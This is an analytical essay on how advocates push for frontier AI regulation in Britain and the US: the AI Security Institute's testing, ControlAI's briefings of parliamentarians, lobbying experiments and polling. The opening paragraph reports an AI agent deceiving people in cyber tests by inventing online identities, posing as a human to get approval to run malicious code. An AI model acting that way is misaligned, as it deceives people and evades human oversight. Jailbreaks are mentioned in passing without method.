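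A finding can also reach the right minister without leading to binding rules. In August AISI disclosed that agents running on two leading models had acted deceptively during its cyber tests. One agent invented online identities to pose as a human and try to get a person's approval to run malicious code on a live website. Narayan told The Indian Express that identifying such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". He treated the episode as proof that testing works, which is reasonable but not an argument for a new law.

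AISI publishes findings and leaves it to others to turn them into rules. When its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stressed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was not meant to recommend policy. This restraint probably helps AISI keep the trust of companies and of ministers who disagree about regulation. It also lets an advocacy group do useful work by drafting a rule to address a published result.

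Tests have a better record of changing what companies do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found, according to Transformer.

### Whether testing takes the place of a law

AISI's success with companies may weaken the case for a law. If testers find flaws and developers fix them voluntarily, a minister can say that the arrangement works. The trends report found that the time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Sceptics can cite this as progress without legislation, though supporters of binding rules can reply that AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

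Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, presented testing as a step to take before regulating. He asked how a government could write sensible laws for a technology it didn't yet fully understand. That is a fair reason to wait a while, but new models appear every few months, so a government that waits for full understanding may never legislate.

Some companies are enthusiastic about government testing. The trade association techUK asked for more AISI funding before October's budget and welcomed the increase, according to its *Budget Bytes*. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. Companies' support for testing doesn't prove that they want it instead of a law, since testing also gives them free help in finding flaws.

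Companies could also withdraw voluntary access. Narayan has called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", and a government that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to threaten them with fines, though no minister has given this as a reason for delay.

AISI replaced a law only if Britain would have passed one without it. That seems unlikely for 2023, because Conservative governments had already declined for years to regulate the technology itself. It is more plausible for the period since Labour promised a bill, because having a respected institute has made delay easier to defend.

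The EU passed its law first and built expertise afterwards. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but unit A3 had no permanent head from the middle of that year until the end of 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety. The law gave the Commission a reason to hire specialists, and they can now demand information that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation could only request. But the specialists arrived late, and there were still few of them when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

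California and New York also passed frontier AI laws without a testing institute, although California's governor relied on a temporary group of experts. Governments can therefore regulate without in-house expertise, and Britain's experience suggests that having it doesn't guarantee regulation. In-house expertise might still make a law modestly more likely, but there are too few cases to tell. Its contribution to regulatory capacity is much easier to see, and that is the main benefit a funder should expect.

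### Making an agency harder to ignore

An agency's supporters can ask for better pay and faster hiring, but in the US they first need a larger budget. In the summer, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would give the US centre a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the committee from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, so anyone who wants a bigger budget has to persuade the appropriators as well. The bill expires in January with the current Congress.

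Kratsios wants the centre to recruit experts for "tours of duty", meaning fixed periods of government service. This would suit people who don't want to leave industry for good, but the agency loses their knowledge when they go. Some will also return to companies whose models they have tested, which creates a risk of regulatory capture. The Associated Press reports that staff have left the US centre, but not where they went. An agency could bar staff from testing a former employer's models and make them wait before joining a company whose models they have tested. Strict versions of these rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, and Burns lost his job even after giving up his shares.

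Secondments can put an expert beside the person who decides, as Leung's two roles do in Britain. The planned move of American officials to the White House might do the same, but the administration has also stopped the centre from publishing, so outsiders can't check whether the advice matches the test results. A secondment is safer when the agency keeps publishing under its own name.

A statute makes an agency harder to abolish or redirect. The US centre's first change of name did little to its daily work, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted at the time, but an administration could have ended the testing without asking Congress. Because a statute would not make anyone listen to the agency, legislators could also require it to publish its assessments, with dangerous details removed, and require the minister or secretary to answer serious findings by a deadline.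 An official who chose not to act would then have to give reasons that legislators could question.

The most valuable addition would be a legal right to test models before release, because voluntary access can disappear. In September AISI confirmed that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* cites anonymous sources who told Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models again, but he didn't name them all. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

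A British right to test models would have limits. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but it couldn't stop the US government from telling the company to withhold the model. The company might then release it late in Britain or not at all. An American right to test would be more useful, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

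Supporters of regulation can also ask a minister to say in advance what would persuade them to legislate. In August Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before release if it was needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A month later AISI had no access to one of the most advanced models, and the government's announced response was to negotiate. If Narayan had said beforehand how long a company could withhold a model before he would seek a legal right to test it, supporters could have held him to it.

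## Briefing lawmakers

An outside group with nobody on a legislator's or minister's staff can still ask for a meeting. In a briefing campaign, advocates explain an issue to as many lawmakers as will see them and ask each one to act on it. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of its campaign. It defines superintelligence as autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. It started briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024, with no contacts in Parliament.

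### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls first looking for parliamentarians already interested in AI, which was slow. Writing to people she had no connection with worked better than she expected. She offered each a 45-minute briefing and kept following up, because silence often just meant a full inbox. At the end of a meeting, she asked which colleagues might be interested.

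Two ControlAI staff attended most meetings. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none, so hardly anyone in these offices has time to read about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap among local politicians in the United States. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

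García Martínez opens by showing the parliamentarian a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. She relies on them because she has no authority to claim herself that AI could kill everyone. Then she explains that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She also brings recent newspaper articles and a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

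Some parliamentarians suspect that the company heads are exaggerating to attract investment. She replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. A staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. The briefing is designed to address these kinds of doubts about the danger. It is less useful for someone who accepts the danger but thinks that British rules would drive away investment.

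ControlAI then asks lawmakers to sign a public statement of three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. The second contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". In the third, signatories call on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

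*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a later account by García Martínez, reports that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. More briefings steadily raised the total to 40 or 50. After that, supporters started introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

### How many signatures the meetings explain

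By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to lgonza and a co-author in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and 93 were at Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed. ControlAI had about three staff working on the UK Parliament and had held more than 160 meetings. The figures come largely from ControlAI. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

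Three people worked for 16 to 20 months, depending on the start date used, or four to five years of staff time in total. They gathered 25 to 31 signatures per year of staff time, which is a lot for an organisation that nobody in Parliament had heard of.

It's less clear how many signatures came from the briefings. ControlAI reports converting about 48.5% of the politicians who didn't support the campaign before their meeting. Even if all 160 meetings were with such politicians, that rate would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures.

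The real number of unexplained signatures is probably higher, because some meetings were follow-ups and others included only staff. By February, García Martínez had given more than 150 briefings, of which 126 were first meetings with parliamentarians themselves. If the same proportion holds for 160 meetings, about 134 were first meetings, which would produce 65 signatures at ControlAI's stated rate and leave 60 of the 125 unexplained. ControlAI would have needed about 258 first meetings to get all 125 at that rate.

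The conversion rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began. ControlAI attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. That leaves between 37 and 55 people who signed for other reasons, perhaps because a colleague asked them or because they already agreed. If colleagues persuaded them, the briefings had a wider effect than the rate measures. If they already agreed, ControlAI found existing supporters, which is useful for organising a vote but doesn't make anyone more inclined to regulate.

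Parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may also have been more sympathetic than those who ignored the emails. ControlAI hasn't said how many it approached, so outsiders can't calculate how many refused.

The share of briefed lawmakers who signed also rose over time. In May 2025, after about 70 briefings, it was one in three. A year later it was 48.5%, which means that roughly 60% of the lawmakers briefed in between must have signed, assuming ControlAI counted the same way both times. Practice and well-known supporters probably helped, but politicians were also hearing more about AI from other sources. Hatz and colleagues found that support for regulating AI among American local officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. News and events can evidently change many politicians' minds in a year, and ControlAI has no comparison group to separate their effect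 from its own.

### From signatures to amendment NC12

ControlAI wants its signatories to speak publicly and then use their powers in Parliament, and some have. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the Lords, called on the UK to lead an international pause. In January 2026 peers raised superintelligence in two debates, one specifically about a moratorium, and asked ministers whether they would consider a prohibition. Such debates make ministers answer in public but don't change the law.

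The first attempt to change the law came in March, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft the clause, and seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent co-sponsored it. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let the government shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The power would have applied only if an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network and that failure posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises.

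NC12 was weaker than the "kill switch" Computer Weekly called it. It provided only that regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never written the regulations.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, in one group with more than a dozen other new clauses on subjects from food retail to electoral registers, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 does not appear to have made it into the bill. When the bill reached the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had to propose a similar shutdown power, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government has since rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which adds that a national switch would only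 work with international agreement on when and how to use it.

ControlAI's next request was much more ambitious. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also require the government to monitor and restrict the resources used to build such a system. By a week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to support the ban, and his government had replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but Mondaq expected the bill to make little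 further progress without government backing.

Seventy names is still impressive for such a demanding request, but the letter came after the breach of Hugging Face and similar incidents at other developers, which may have persuaded some of the signatories. Those incidents may also have prompted the clause on AI companies that the government proposed in October. ControlAI's supporters had been asking for AI powers in that bill since March, but the government chose different ones.

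### What experiments on emails and lobbying found

Nobody has tested ControlAI's campaign against a randomly chosen comparison group. Political scientists have tested similar outreach in American state legislatures, and the results at first seem to conflict.

Late in 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of the three types came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics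 and social effects.

Schiff and Schiff found that emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than the control email, and emails with a story got 34% more. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. The ethical version did as well as the economic one, regardless of party.

"Engagement" meant that someone in the office clicked a link to more material, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. It did not include supporting a bill or changing an opinion. The percentages are relative, so if five in 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the number to between six and seven. The study took place a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more novel. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that the effect would be smaller now that nearly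 every state has debated the subject.

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states to test whether lobbyists' expertise changes the positions legislators take in public.

| Date and lobbyist | Legislators | Measure of support | Without the lobbyist's information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016, citizen advocate | 81, Southern state | Cosponsoring any of 16 veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
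| May 2016, a college's in-house lobbyist | 210, Northern state | Tweeting support for two education budget items | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| January 2017, the same lobbyist | 206, Northern state | Tweeting support for the same two items | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| March 2018, president of a colleges' association | 196, Northern state | Tweeting support for student aid | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The first experiment is the closest to what ControlAI does, because the advocate briefed legislators face to face. He was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. In the other three experiments, the lobbyists sent a research sheet or economic forecasts by email, and in 2017 by post as well.

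In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to a different set of legislators. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he covered, compared with 16.3% in the control group, but much of that gap arose because by chance he had covered two already popular bills more often than the others. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at four percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be luck. Zelizer's experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found an effect of about the same size, which makes this one more believable. On its own, though, the 2016 experiment doesn't show that staff persuade legislators better than visitors do.

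Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbyists did change legislators' public positions by taking their staff to dinner, while lobbying the staff inside the capitol building did not. García Martínez learned a similar lesson when an MP offered to join a long queue to buy drinks. She declined because she was worried about the time, but her colleague accepted and told her afterwards that an advocate who rushes through her talking points looks like she has something to sell.

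### Why both results can be true

Schiff and Schiff's result is a good reason to send legislators cold emails, but a poor reason to expect those emails to win votes. An email can easily get an office to click on a link without persuading the legislator to cosponsor a bill, because clicking takes only a little attention and commits the office to nothing, while cosponsoring means taking a position that colleagues, donors and voters can see.

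The two studies' numbers are also closer than they look. In May 2016, legislators who hadn't received the research sheet on that budget item posted about six tweets of support, and those who had received it posted about three. If the sheet had raised support by the same 34% that Schiff and Schiff found for stories, the increase would have been one percentage point. An experiment with so few tweets could not have detected or ruled out an increase that small.

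Half of the politicians ControlAI met signed its statement, while the veterans' advocate apparently persuaded nobody. This difference is harder to explain. The advocate met nearly everyone on a randomly chosen list, while ControlAI met people who had chosen to reply. His legislators also already had views on benefits for veterans, whereas few British politicians had a view on superintelligence. His bills were well on their way through the legislature when he began lobbying. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more early on, when politicians are still deciding which subjects to take up and what a bill should contain.

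If this is right, briefings are most useful for introducing frontier AI to politicians who have not thought about it. They would be much less useful for saving the FRONTIER Act in the last week before a vote, when most members will already have a position and a reason for it.

### The access that companies have

Companies also brief politicians, and they meet more often with the ones who make decisions. In official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and technology companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. Of the industry meetings, 314 were with ministers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times. All organisations from outside the industry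 had 28 meetings combined.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, since ControlAI mainly approached backbenchers rather than ministers. A technology minister also has good reasons to meet companies that invest in the country or supply its government. But the count leaves out informal contact and meetings with ministers' advisers, so the companies probably have more access than it shows.

This imbalance matters a lot in Britain, where ministers control the parliamentary timetable. A backbencher who has signed the statement could therefore help most by taking an advocate to see the minister. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but one briefing competes with hundreds of industry meetings.

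American companies also have large lobbying teams. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though most of them presumably spent much of their time on other subjects. ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the US, who briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over about nine months.

Corporate lobbying may still influence lawmakers despite the results of these experiments, because Camp and colleagues tested technical information about bills that were already written. A company can also offer a minister a new data centre, and it can make its case before anyone has drafted a bill.

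### Letting lawmakers try the models

A live demonstration may affect politicians more than an explanation if their only experience of AI is an unreliable chatbot. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee invited all members of the House to a closed session with government counterterrorism researchers. Members saw how people can misuse AI models that have lost their safeguards, and could question the models directly. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) reproduces Politico's account of their reactions. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "really scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity, was struck by how easily anyone could get such tools.

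Both reactions came from Republicans on the committee that organised the session, and a federal law needs Republican votes. It isn't clear that the session made them more inclined to regulate frontier developers. A member who has watched someone misuse a model could reasonably want tougher policing of terrorists or limits on models that anyone can download and alter. To persuade members to support audits of frontier developers, somebody would have to explain which duty on a developer would have prevented what they saw. It would help to have that duty drafted by the end of the session, while the members were still alarmed.

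A demonstration can also mislead, because presenters choose examples that work. Members can't tell how often the same request would fail or whether a search engine would have given the same answer. Presenters can deal with this by showing failures too and letting sceptical members choose some of the questions.

### Written evidence to agencies

In the United States, anyone can also brief an agency in writing. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies can also ask for information before proposing a rule.

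*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many in comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. So businesses were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, at least through public comments. They can also reach officials in other ways, including private meetings, where nobody has to cite sources.

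Commenters who cite more evidence don't necessarily have more influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge comments mainly to protect a rule in court. Large numbers of identical comments have had little measurable influence, while respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An advocacy group would therefore do better to write one good technical comment than to collect 10,000 copies of a form letter.

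Comments mostly affect what a rule says, because an agency that has proposed a rule has usually decided it wants one. They can make an agency more inclined to regulate when it is still unsure, for example if it has asked whether anyone can audit a frontier model reliably and a commenter sends it a tested method. Comments can also help defend against deregulation. The Federal Trade Commission invited comments on its proposal to treat some state AI laws as preempted, and legal objections on the record could help a state that later has to defend its law in court.

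### Choosing whom to brief

In Britain, ControlAI concentrated on briefing politicians rather than their staff. Of its first 140 introductory briefings, 126 included a parliamentarian and the other 14 were with staff alone. This made sense because a staffer can't sign a public statement, and British parliamentarians have so few staff that they do much of their own thinking about new subjects.

Members of Congress have larger offices, and a staffer who handles technology will often write the recommendation that the member reads before a vote. ControlAI's own US figures reflect this, since it briefed staff in five offices for every member it briefed. With a member of the committee handling the FRONTIER Act, a sensible approach is to start with that staffer, learn the member's objection, and ask to meet the member only once the campaign has an answer. A campaign that wants a public commitment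 will still have to meet the member eventually.

### Extinction or nearer harms

More than 100 parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement containing the word "extinction", although several MPs and staffers had told ControlAI that nobody would. But ControlAI never tried a milder statement on a comparable group, and a milder one might have attracted 200 signatures. Schiff and Schiff's experiment doesn't show whether milder wording would have done better, since its emails were about competition and ethics.

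The wording may also have made the statement easier to sign than it sounds. It says that experts have warned of extinction, but signatories don't have to agree with them. Signatories themselves assert only that superintelligent AI would compromise security and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate. Politicians could comfortably sign it whether they were worried about cyberattacks or human extinction.

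This helps build a coalition, but it means signatories may want different laws. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). Investing in British AI is compatible with regulating it, but a minister could give Berger the investment and postpone the regulation.

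Near-term harms are easier to demonstrate, and they can lead politicians to the larger subject. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians wonder whether existing law was adequate and ask to learn more. But they may then write a law that covers only deepfakes. Advocates who want rules on frontier development should use a near-term harm that those rules would also reduce, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that its developer had not tested properly. They should also give every party the same account, as García Martínez advises, because politicians talk to each other and will stop trusting someone whose message changes.

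### A broad statement or a specific bill

A broad statement is easier to sign, so it gains signatures faster. ControlAI's statement also had the advantage of asking a Labour government to do what Labour had promised. It was a good choice for an unknown organisation that needed its first supporters. But the statement doesn't specify the rules, so another hundred signatures wouldn't help Burnham's ministers decide how far the rules should go.

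The number of supporters can fall sharply once a campaign names a particular law. About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May 2026, and 12, including Sobel, had sponsored NC12. Some of the others may have supported the clause without sponsoring it, but someone planning a vote should count the 12 as supporters and ask the rest where they stand.

A specific proposal also gives the government something definite to reject, as happened with the superintelligence ban. Rejection can still be useful, since the minister has to give a reason and the next draft can address it. García Martínez compares a policy to a building and says an advocate should protect the walls that hold it up but give way over a windowsill. For ControlAI, the prohibition is one of those walls. Miotti, who heads the organisation, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing AI development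 would do nothing about the extinction threat. A group that would accept audits and incident reporting has much more room to bargain with ministers, who have already said they would consider reporting.

Advocates can also make useful requests that are smaller than a bill. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he or she could do about the problem, and she now raises possible next steps much earlier. In the Lords, Clement-Jones and Beeban Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to a definition in the cybersecurity bill. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they wanted to find out whether the bill already covered generative AI models. An amendment like that can be useful without winning a majority, because the minister has to explain what the bill covers. If the minister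 says it leaves out frontier models, the advocate knows which clause to ask for next.

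## Raising public pressure

A minister who did nothing after a good briefing may still act if voters would punish the delay. Most people in Britain and the United States already think AI needs rules, but the issue has not been a priority for them. Even so, campaigners often try to create pressure by persuading more people that rules are needed.

Suppose 70 of every 100 voters in a state favour a frontier AI law and 30 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a senator who backs the law gains 1.4 votes and loses 3. Opponents can easily be more motivated if some of them expect to lose a job or an investment because of the law. If ten opponents become supporters and the rates stay the same, the senator still gains only 1.6 votes and loses 2. If instead 5% of the original 70 supporters would change their vote over it, the senator gains 3.5 votes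 and loses 3.

### Years of majorities

*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from several countries. Between 2020 and 2022, support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% in the US and from 66% to 80% in the UK. So most people in both countries wanted regulation before ChatGPT came out, but neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a frontier AI law.

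The same gap was visible in December 2025. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Navigator Research, a polling project with progressive advisers. It found that 60% wanted more regulation of AI, with Democrats and Republicans only four points apart. But few voters made AI a top issue, and most either trusted neither party to handle it or didn't know whom to trust. In another poll that month, Americans named up to five priorities for the government in their own words, and about seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44% immigration and 41% health care (AP-NORC, *2026*, 2025).

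### How the question changes the answer

AI became more salient in 2026, but how salient it appears depends on how the pollster asked. Fox News asked about AI regulation by itself in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), so respondents could call it urgent without comparing it with anything else. Pew Research Center had voters rate 16 issues separately in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), so they could call every one of them very important. Navigator Research (2026) ranked 20 issues as priorities for the president and Congress. Blue Rose Research used the strictest method in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a forced trade-off in which choosing one issue means passing over another.

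The highest figure from an actual election comes from NBC News' exit poll, in which 23% of voters called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

| Pollster and date | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | Said how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
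| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Said how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Rated 16 issues separately | 44% very important, 11th of 16 |
| Navigator Research, March 2026 | Chose priorities for the president and Congress | 16th of 20 |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Chose between competing issues | 30th of 40 |

Some of the spread reflects real change, since Blue Rose found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked. But if a campaign quotes 56% to a sceptical senator, her staff will probably reply that AI came 11th in Pew's list, where 84% called the economy very important. The subject of NBC's question is also uncertain. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres, while Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it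 was about AI and data centres together.

Pew also found that AI was very important to 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates but only 34% of those who preferred Republicans. A federal law needs support from Republican senators, whose voters have so far given them less reason to worry about the issue.

Questions about support for regulation can also be too vague to show what voters would accept. In Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), the 91% includes everyone who wanted any regulation, even someone who only wants labels on deepfakes. The figure for "significant" regulation was 57%. *New Polling*, from the advocacy group AIPI, reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails", against 6% who favoured no regulation. Few people would object to "guardrails", so this result doesn't show much about whether they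 would accept a particular law.

A description inside the question can change the result even more. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centres power the internet for "remote work, education, and telehealth" and then asked about building one nearby. They favoured it by 49% to 40%. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 21% in support and 49% opposed, with more people taking neither side than in the Napolitan poll. The polls differed in other ways too, but the description very probably explains some of the gap.

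The safest comparison is between answers to the same question from the same pollster at two dates. A campaign that commissions its own poll should list AI among other issues, name the bill and its likely cost, and ask whether voters would oppose a candidate of their own party over the bill. The result will be much lower than 91%, but a legislator's staff will find it harder to dismiss.

### Which messages people respond to

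In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran the largest recent experiment on what kinds of AI rules people want, with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. It was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either the government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each affected the choice.

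Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety (roughly 56% against 44%), about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was especially strong in the UK, Germany and the US, but in China it was too weak to rule out chance. American respondents also preferred government to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left–right political position made no difference to these choices, but people who thought AI risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

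This is good evidence that a campaign should talk about safety, but weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing "safety", whereas opponents of a real law would describe its drawbacks.

Some pollsters have therefore put the opposing case to voters. The most common American objection is that regulation would let China win. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, April 2026) reported that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when told that the US might lose its lead. Similarly, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still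 supported all five domestic proposals in the survey. The China argument may still persuade officials, who hear it from the president, but it doesn't seem to have turned the public against rules.

None of these surveys shows that a message changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers have to show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their later answers. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 10,800 people in the US and UK read headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. So a campaign can probably mention extinction without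 losing people who care about jobs or bias, though the experiment measured concern and not support for a law.

A message about danger also leaves open who should deal with it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in which 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at least six out of ten. When asked whom they would trust to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", followed by partnerships between countries or between government and companies. In Verasight's April survey, only 28% thought the government should be responsible for AI safety, while 43% chose the companies. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

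Opponents of a bill can use this distrust without disputing the danger, by asking whether voters want officials who don't understand AI to control it. One possible answer is to keep the law binding but have independent auditors do the testing instead of the government. A useful message experiment would compare support for the bill with government testing and with independent auditors, include the opponents' best attack, and survey the same people again a month later.

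### Whether opinion moves policy

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether Congress followed the American public in its attention to AI. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 tweets from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He sorted them by whether they dealt with AI's ethical and social effects, its economic promise, or competition with other countries. He then used time-series models to test whether a rise in one group's attention tended to come before a rise in another's.

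Public attention to AI predicted later attention from Congress, and this link was stronger than any other between the public, the press and politicians. It held when the public discussed AI in general or its economic side, but public discussion of AI ethics did not predict attention from Congress.

Schiff's counts suggest that the public had less room to lead Congress on ethics because members were already talking about it much more. Ethics was the subject of 28% of tweets from Congress, compared with 5% of the public's, so the result may not mean that politicians ignore the public's moral concerns. Congress as a whole also posted only 413 tweets about ethics in three years, or about one every two or three days. Schiff warns that his methods give only limited evidence of causation, because a news story could have influenced the public first and politicians shortly afterwards. The study period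 also ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

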